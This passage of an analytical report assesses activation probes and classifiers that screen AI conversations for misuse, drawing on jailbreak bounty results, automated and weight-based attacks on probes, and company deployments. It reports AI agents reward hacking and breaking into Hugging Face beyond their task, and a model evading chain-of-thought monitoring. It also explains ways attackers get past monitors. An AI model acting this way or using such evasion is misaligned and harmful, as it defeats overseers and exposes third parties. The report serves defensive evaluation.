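Using MultiMax nearly halved the probe's misses on stories but also nearly doubled the share of harmless security questions flagged, from 6.71% to 12.75%. Part of the selected probe's weakness may therefore come from how strict it is rather than from a lack of information in the activations.

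Kramár and colleagues call the story test "adaptive red teaming", but Gemini wrote each story in a single attempt. An earlier version gave the attacking model feedback and let it try again, but this did not work significantly better. Even without learning from failures, a real attacker can submit several stories. If each story had an independent 42.46% chance of getting past the probe, at least one of five would get past it 94% of the time. The true figure would be lower because stories about the same request are not independent.

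The researchers acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. They also cite work arguing that doing so may be impossible.

### People attacking the production system

Anthropic's tests with human attackers are closer to real misuse, because the attackers could see what failed and try something else. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues offered maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign, for jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about CBRN weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as one from a model without safeguards. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five questions, and a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on all eight.

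People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the probe-based production system. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The researchers had tested three earlier designs, all using only text classifiers:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
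| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Production system with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The production system has the lowest rate, but one vulnerability is very little evidence. Suppose it were exactly as weak as the oldest system. At that system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities. The probability of finding one or none would then be:

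e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 12%

An equally weak system would therefore do this well in about one test in eight. The evidence of improvement over the cascade of two text classifiers is weaker still. At the cascade's rate, testers would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none almost half the time. The test does not establish that adding the probe made the system harder to attack.

The evidence is better for judging the answer together with the question. The three newer designs, which do this, had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the design that does not. If all four systems were equally weak, a difference at least this favourable to the newer designs would occur less than 5% of the time. This calculation assumes the attempts are independent, but one person's discovery can lead to several successful attacks.

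The conditions also changed between tests. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their grading criteria, for practice. It also raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and lowered them for attacks that answered fewer questions. The practice questions should have helped the attackers, but the new rewards gave them less reason to report an attack that worked on only six questions. Participants also no longer had to spend credits to use the model, so they may have made more careless attempts, which would lower the rate.

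The systems also protected different models. The oldest protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two Claude Opus 4, and the production system Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers do not think the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 affected the comparison much, because earlier work found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers.

A universal jailbreak may exist even if testers found none. If people found them at a steady rate, averaging one per 580 hours, they would still have a 5% chance of finding none in 1,736 hours. A state or a well-funded group could easily spend more time than that.

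An attacker's success depends on skill as well as time. People in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the cascade of two text classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also found that some attacks succeeded without fooling a classifier, because bugs in the surrounding software let harmful exchanges through.

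### Automated search

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking on Anthropic's deployed classifiers. This method uses software to search for text that makes a classifier misclassify a request, without access to the classifier's weights. Of 25 harmful biology requests, 92% to 100% got past the classifier, depending on which of three Claude models it protected. The classifier evaluated whole exchanges, but whether it included a probe is unclear.

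The result shows that a test on recorded attacks can predict little. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the Claude models it tested among the attacks it assembled from known techniques, but an automated search against Anthropic's classifiers for somewhat older Claude models succeeded almost every time.

A search like this has to send many requests to the live system, which will probably block a large share of them. The provider can look for accounts with that pattern and close them before the search finishes. Account monitoring is therefore an important addition to a screen that judges one exchange at a time.

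### Attackers who have the model's weights

Later studies found that probes hold up well against some attacks, but not against attackers who target the probe itself. An attacker with the weights can optimise inputs so that a probe classifies the activations as harmless even though the model gives a harmful answer. These findings limit an earlier claim in *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, which reported that simple probes were about as accurate as strong text classifiers and more robust "across all levels of access".

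Aremu and colleagues compared an ordinary probe on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, with two text classifiers and a new kind of probe. They used an automated attack that repeatedly rewrites prompts. In the first version, it tried only to make the model comply. In the second, it also tried to get past a monitor similar to the one in use. With 1% of harmless exchanges flagged, the monitors missed these shares of the harmful responses:

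| Monitor | Attack on the model alone | Attack adapted to a similar monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (text) | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard (text) | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% |
| Probe with a secret key | 68% | 37% |

The ordinary probe did better than both text classifiers before the attack was adapted and worse than both afterwards. A second probe trained on the same model has nearly the same weights, so an attack that gets past it will usually get past the original too.

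However, the comparison probably makes text classifiers look too good. The adapted attack was less successful against them than the attack that ignored them, which suggests it was poorly adapted. For both classifiers, the attacker practised on a smaller version of Qwen3Guard, which is not a close match for Llama Guard. Anyone can download the exact text classifiers that Aremu and colleagues tested, and practising on those would probably work better.

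The researchers' proposed remedy is the secret key, a random direction in the activations. They fine-tune the guarded model so that its activations move in that direction when it gives a harmful answer. An attacker who knows the method but not the direction can only practise on a model with a different key. Practising on four keys at once did not help. Of 1,000 attacks, 16 got past all four monitors, and only 6 of those also got past a fifth monitor with a new key.

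Fine-tuning the model this way lowered its score by 2.2 percentage points on a programming test and 1.7 on a mathematics test. The method also assumes that attackers never learn the monitor's verdict. Halting an answer reveals the verdict, so the secret key is better suited to silent monitoring, where the provider reviews flagged exchanges later.

Two studies of prompt injection also tested optimised attacks on probes. The attackers had full access to the models:

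- *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports that an attack optimised against one probe reduced the share of injections it caught from 100% to 47.5%. The same attack barely affected a text classifier, which went from 62.5% to 60%.
- *BASIS* (2026) tested a cascade of probes. The most effective attack reduced the share of successful injections that one probe caught from 94% to 73.3%, and 24% of attacks then got past the whole defence, compared with 0.6% before. The cascade blocked every attack in the other adaptive tests, but each test used only 50 examples.

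Both studies used small open models. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* also tested its response-time probe against adaptive attacks, but the errors in its evaluation code mean those results are unsupported too.

The text classifier's small loss in the first study suggests that an attack on a probe often fails against a text classifier. It doesn't show that text classifiers are harder to attack, since nobody optimised the attack against one. Probes and text classifiers already tend to make different mistakes, and this result is another reason to combine them. An attacker would then have to fool both at once and still get a useful answer from the model, which is harder than fooling either alone.

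A cascade provides only part of this benefit. In Anthropic's production system, an attacker only has to fool the probe, because the text classifier only runs on exchanges that the probe flags. That means keeping a harmful exchange's probe score below the top 5.5% of conversations. If the probe had to block exchanges by itself at a refusal rate of 0.05%, the attacker would only have to stay below the top 0.05%. A low threshold for escalation therefore makes the system more secure, but it also uses more compute.

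### What a disguise costs the attacker

A jailbreak that gets past the screen is less useful to an attacker if it also makes the model's answers worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured this effect with GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science where guessing would score about 25%. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split up the question and disguised the answer. The first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half. A person without training in the field would have trouble telling which answers were wrong.

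The researchers saw the difference between the two scores as a warning that attackers could probably find disguises that reduce a model's performance even less. Zhu and colleagues later tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless biology and science questions, and found that the scores of more capable models fell less. On average, the jailbreaks reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 33.1%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.6's score by only 7.7% when it was allowed to reason at length.

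Much of the improvement comes from better decoding of ciphers, which many of the jailbreaks use. The smaller models often failed because they could not read the question. A probe on a model that can decode the cipher should have an advantage over a small text classifier that cannot, although the study did not test this.

Boundary Point Jailbreaking leaves the question unchanged, so it avoids most of the loss in model performance. It reduced Opus 4.6's score by only 2%, whereas one complicated cipher got past the classifier 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the models' performance by roughly a third.

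Jailbreaks still make models perform worse on some tasks. Across all models, they reduced scores by 21.8% on the test requiring the most reasoning and by 12% on the one relying mostly on recall. In a preliminary experiment with Opus 4.6 working as an agent, a selection of jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40%. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that developers not count on this loss when arguing that a model is safe to release.

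### When the attacker runs the model

A probe on a company's servers gives no protection once someone downloads the model's weights and runs them elsewhere. The probe is a separate set of weights, and it works only if the software running the model sends it the activations and acts on its score. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can use software that does neither.

Including the probe in the download would not help much, because the user could delete it or set the threshold so high that it never triggers. Building it more deeply into the model would make it harder to remove, but someone who can change the weights could still retrain the model. Retraining can also remove trained refusals. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write many of the harmful requests in their test.

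A company can still put a probe on an open-weight model it hosts, and stop misuse by people who lack the hardware or skill to run it themselves. But attackers can practise on a downloaded copy, where the company cannot see their failed attempts, and then send only the attacks that worked to the hosted model.

Keeping the weights private makes such practice less useful but doesn't prevent it. Aremu and colleagues developed attacks on Mistral-7B and sent them unchanged to Qwen2.5-7B. With no monitor, 12% to 32% of them drew harmful answers, depending on the type of attack. With the secret-key probe, 0.2% to 13% drew harmful answers and went undetected.

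## What have companies deployed, and what have they disclosed?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have reported running probes on conversations with their users, and Goodfire sells probes for open-weight models that other companies host. A deployed probe may score real conversations without affecting them, pass suspicious ones to another classifier, or stop answers itself. Companies use "classifier" for both probes and text classifiers, so when a company reports that a classifier blocked a request, it is often unclear whether anything read the model's activations. OpenAI's term "activation classifier" is clearer because it can only mean a probe.

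### Anthropic's month in the shadows

Anthropic tested its probe-based system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month in a shadow deployment. The system recorded which exchanges it would have refused as help with CBRN weapons, but users still received their answers.

A shadow deployment lets a developer see how a screen handles real traffic before it blocks any customer's answer. If the developer saves the scores, it can also work out, without another trial, how many exchanges other thresholds would have blocked. Suppose 500 exchanges in a million scored above the chosen threshold and 200 above a higher one. The higher threshold would have avoided 300 refusals per million exchanges. The developer would still need a collection of harmful exchanges to learn how many more attacks the higher threshold lets through.

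However, people behave differently once a system starts refusing. If a student asks five questions in a row about how nerve agents affect the body, and the system would refuse them all, the shadow log records five refusals. In live use, the student might give up after one refusal, or reword the first question eight times and get nine. The refusal rate from a shadow deployment is therefore only an estimate of the live rate, and could be too high or too low.

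Attackers also change their behaviour in response to a new system, but during a shadow deployment they cannot see which of their requests it would have blocked. A month of such traffic therefore provides almost no evidence about how well the system resists deliberate evasion, and Anthropic relied on separate tests with paid attackers to measure that. A shadow deployment also doesn't test the software that cuts off an answer, because that software is never triggered.

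Anthropic's announcement describes the trial as a month of "deployment" without mentioning that it ran in shadow mode. It also presents the 0.05% refusal rate as a rate on harmless queries, but the measurement counts all refusals, whether or not they were correct. Readers who see only the announcement could easily conclude that the system had refused real users for a month and that Anthropic knew which refusals were mistakes.

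The announcement reports an 87% improvement over the first Constitutional Classifiers, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The older figure is based on only about 19 of 5,000 conversations, which is consistent with a true rate between roughly 0.23% and 0.59%, so the real reduction might be anywhere from 78% to 92%. Anthropic's estimate of about 1% extra computation assumes traffic to Claude Opus 4, not the Sonnet 4.5 traffic in the trial.

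Anthropic has since used probes alongside text classifiers to stop answers in progress, but press reports and user complaints rarely show whether a probe or a classifier stopped a request.

### Google's probes in Gemini

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues reported that their findings had informed the deployment of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. The deployed system may not use the same probe, threshold or training data as their research.

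The published error rates are therefore for the research probes, which read Gemini 2.5 Flash's internal states to screen users' inputs for cyberattack requests. Google may well have changed the probes' design before deploying them.

In January 2026, *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, described cascades that begin with a probe as deployed at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That goes somewhat further than the two companies' studies. Anthropic had run its cascade on real traffic, but only in shadow mode. Google reported using probes live, but did not establish that a language model reviews what they flag.

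### OpenAI's activation classifiers

OpenAI uses probes to screen its customers' conversations as well as its own agents. Its system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's risks and safeguards, introduces activation classifiers for two versions of the model, Sol and Terra. The classifiers focus on sensitive domains and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that they detect the abuse of cyber capabilities, among other things.

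According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, OpenAI's system pauses the stream of text if the model's activations suggest that harmful content is coming. A separate check then determines whether the answer is blocked or resumes.

In GPT-5.6, a two-tier monitor runs alongside the activation classifiers. According to NeuralTrust, a fast classifier first checks whether any part of a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. If so, a second model, trained to reason about safety, examines the content. OpenAI described a topic classifier for biology in 2025, so this part of the design is older than the activation classifiers.

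A topic classifier's task is easier than a misuse probe's because it does not require judging what the user wants. A student's question about how vaccines work and a terrorist's question about how to defeat them are both about biology, so the classifier should send both to a second model, which has to tell them apart. Suppose that 3% of exchanges concern the monitored topics and that one exchange in 10,000 overall is harmful. Even if the classifier misses nothing, the second model will read 300 exchanges for every harmful one. This is not necessarily wasteful, since Anthropic's probe escalated more traffic, 5.5%, while looking for a much narrower category.

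An exchange never reaches the second model if the topic classifier misses its topic, for example because an attacker has disguised a pathogen as a sourdough starter. A probe might still flag the exchange, so the two kinds of first stage should fail on somewhat different attacks, although OpenAI's descriptions do not establish how often this happens.

Other systems look for unsafe patterns that only become clear across several conversations. OpenAI justifies using so many layers by arguing that severe harm requires a series of successful steps, and that safeguards can place barriers throughout the series. Each further step also gives account-level monitoring more evidence.

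### What "ten times more" means

OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. Because the figure counts potentially harmful activity, the increase could come from stopping more attacks, blocking more harmless activity by mistake, or both.

Suppose the earlier safeguards blocked 100 exchanges in a million and the new ones block 1,000. If the million included only 300 real attacks, at least 700 of the 1,000 blocks would be mistakes, but if it included 2,000, all 1,000 could be correct. The tenfold figure is compatible with both cases. It also covers the cyber safeguards as a group, so it does not show how much the activation classifiers added.

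OpenAI acknowledges that some of the extra blocking affects harmless users. It says it is being deliberately conservative at first and will adjust its approach as it learns from real use. In ChatGPT and its programming agent Codex, users can easily retry blocked prompts on a less capable model. Anthropic similarly hands flagged requests to another Claude model.

OpenAI kept the same set of safeguards for the updates to GPT-5.6 that it released in August 2026.

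### From GPT-5.6 to Astra

OpenAI's next major model, Astra, was the first the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. Attackers therefore have much more to gain from misusing Astra than from misusing earlier models, and an exchange that screening misses can do much more harm.

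In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it built on the improvements made for GPT-5.6, including the activation classifiers. The document does not state outright that Astra also uses activation classifiers, but OpenAI probably kept them, since Astra is a more dangerous model. The document emphasises better trained refusals and monitoring with more context from a user's other conversations. Astra also refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

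The published measurement covers the trained refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

If a probe caught nine in ten of the remaining requests, only 0.85% would get past both safeguards on Astra, compared with 4.1% on Sol. This assumes that attacks that defeat the model's training are no more likely than others to defeat the probe. That is optimistic, because a disguise that gets a request past the model's training may also make the activations look harmless. Testing each safeguard separately helps identify which one has weakened, but measuring how much gets through requires testing the whole system.

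As a further safeguard, OpenAI planned to limit access to Astra's advanced cyber capabilities, offering them first to a small group of testers and then, through a programme called Daybreak Blue, to more people doing defensive work. The company expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

### OpenAI's own agents

*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, which OpenAI published on 29 October 2026, describes activation probes that form the first layer, "Layer 0", of the company's internal monitoring. Unlike the classifiers on GPT-5.6, these probes are meant to detect unauthorised behaviour by agents when OpenAI uses its own models. The document deals with outside use of Astra separately, so its description of Layer 0 is not evidence that OpenAI screens customers' requests in the same way.

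An incident in July 2026 shows why a company might want to monitor its own agents. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. According to OpenAI, later tests indicated that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. This suggests that the agents were running without some of those safeguards.

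Monitoring for misuse by people overlaps with monitoring for misbehavior by the model itself. An agent that breaks into a server may produce the same commands whether a criminal told it to or it chose to do so while pursuing another goal, and a classifier for cyberattacks could flag both. The overlap ends when the actions look innocent and only the motive is wrong. For example, a misuse probe would be unlikely to detect an agent that quietly edits its own test results. Goodfire's researchers trained probes specifically for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly, after finding a clear internal signal that accompanies it.

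The response to a flag differs too. OpenAI can inspect everything its internal agents do, stop them without upsetting a customer, and have an investigator spend an hour on a single case. A company running a public chatbot has a fraction of a second to decide how to respond, usually without knowing who the user is.

OpenAI has added a misalignment monitor, modelled on its internal one, for outside users of Astra. Its classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and stop potentially unauthorised activity. *Path to Astra* describes the monitor as checking the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but does not state whether the classifiers also read activations.

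Relying on monitoring of a model's written reasoning may become riskier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded this monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some of OpenAI's tests, and expects the monitoring to lose much of its value where it matters most. Activations are an obvious second source of evidence, but a probe will not necessarily detect intentions that a model keeps out of its written reasoning.

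### Probes for models that anyone can download

In all the deployments above, the model's developer also runs it. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 usually reach the public through other companies. In October 2026, Goodfire and Baseten, which hosts AI models for customers, introduced a monitoring product for these models. Customers choose which harms to detect and what happens when an exchange is flagged, from recording it to refusing it.

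The Kimi K3 probes flag too many harmless sessions for a customer to refuse every flagged session. They could still be useful for logging, where a reviewer would use the flags only to decide which sessions to look at first.

The case for having the hosting company run such a monitor starts with its access to the activations. Suppose a small firm builds a homework assistant on an open-weight model and rents the computing from a host. The lab that trained the model published the weights and has no connection to the conversation. The firm sends text to the host and gets text back. Only the host runs the forward pass, so no one else can read the activations without running the model a second time.

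Screening by the host could also cost less, because a host that serves the same model to a thousand firms can fit and test one set of probes for all of them. Otherwise, each firm would have to pay for its own text classifier, and many small firms would probably go without.

These arguments show that the host is best able to run a probe, but not that it should decide what counts as misuse. The homework firm knows that its users are teenagers, and a security company on the same host knows that its users test software for weaknesses, but the host sees only the exchanges. Letting customers choose which harms to screen for and how to respond gives the decision to those who know the context.

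An optional monitor works well when the customer is honest and some of the customer's users are not, but a customer who is misusing the model can leave it off. A host could address this by making a few probes compulsory, for instance those for biological weapons, and leaving the rest to the customer. Customers who dislike the compulsory probes could move to a host without them or run the model on their own machines, so one host acting alone would mostly inconvenience attackers who lack the money or skill to leave.

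Monitoring by the host also raises privacy concerns, since many firms choose an open-weight model partly to control where their data goes. A probe that runs during the forward pass and keeps only a score reveals less than a second model that reads and stores the text. But a log of flagged exchanges contains the conversations people would most want to keep private.

### Testing from the outside

Almost all the evidence so far comes from companies that built or sell the safeguards. Independent tests of deployed systems usually examine all the safeguards together. FAR.AI's leaderboard, for example, shows large differences between companies but not which safeguard layer was responsible.

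A tester can learn more if the developer provides versions of the model with some layers switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes such a test. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, received several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026:

- One had neither trained refusals nor system-level classifiers for biology, which let the testers measure what the model could do.
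- Another had trained refusals but no system-level classifiers.
- Others had the full set of safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public.

The early version without system-level classifiers rarely refused a set of requests about evading screening, presumably the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. SecureBio had found no such weakness in earlier models that it tested with the classifiers off, including GPT-6 Astra. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards refused throughout the assessment.

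This suggests that the system-level classifiers provided most of the protection on this task until OpenAI repaired the trained refusals. Anyone who tested only the public version would have seen perfect refusals and missed that one of the two layers had almost stopped working. The result also supports having a screen that does not depend on the model's trained refusals. Mowshowitz notes that, in the same release, OpenAI adjusted the model's boundaries for high-risk requests after observing that its resistance to jailbreaks had declined.

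SecureBio refers to system-level biological classifiers without stating whether they read text or activations, so the result cannot be credited to probes. SecureBio also had little time for testing. It received the first versions on 26 October and updated ones on 6 November, and delivered its final report a week later. That is enough time to find a large failure on a prepared set of requests, but a patient attacker can spend months trying.

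The public record for the deployments that clearly use activations looks like this:

| Deployment | Harms | What the probe reads | What a flag triggers | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | CBRN weapons | Input and response | Second stage; no action on users during the shadow trial | Developer's traffic data; attackers paid by the developer |
| Google, public versions of Gemini | Misuse; cyberattacks in the study | Inputs, in the study | A language model for uncertain cases, in the study | Developer's tests on private data |
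| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | Sensitive domains, including cyber abuse | The answer during generation | Pause, then a separate check | Developer's system card |
| OpenAI, internal agents | Unauthorised behaviour by the model | Internal traffic | Review by a model, then investigation | Developer's tests and audits |
| Goodfire and Baseten, open-weight models | Selected by the customer | Sessions | Selected by the customer, from logging to refusal | Seller's tests |

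Developers' measurements have some value because they include unfavourable results. For example, Anthropic reported that its probe raised extra flags on harmless scientific requests, and Google reported that its probes missed many attacks rewritten as stories. But companies choose what to measure and when to publish, and sellers have an interest in favourable comparisons. The evidence shows that large companies can run probes at scale. It is much weaker on how much misuse the probes prevent, since outsiders cannot check how many harmful exchanges went unnoticed.

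Outside testers could fill part of this gap fairly easily. To measure what a probe contributes, they would need the same model with the probe on and off, and enough time to adapt their attacks to each version. False alarms are harder to check because the relevant conversations are private. A developer could let an auditor examine a random sample of refusals under strict confidentiality, or run the auditor's own harmless test prompts through the live system and report every verdict.
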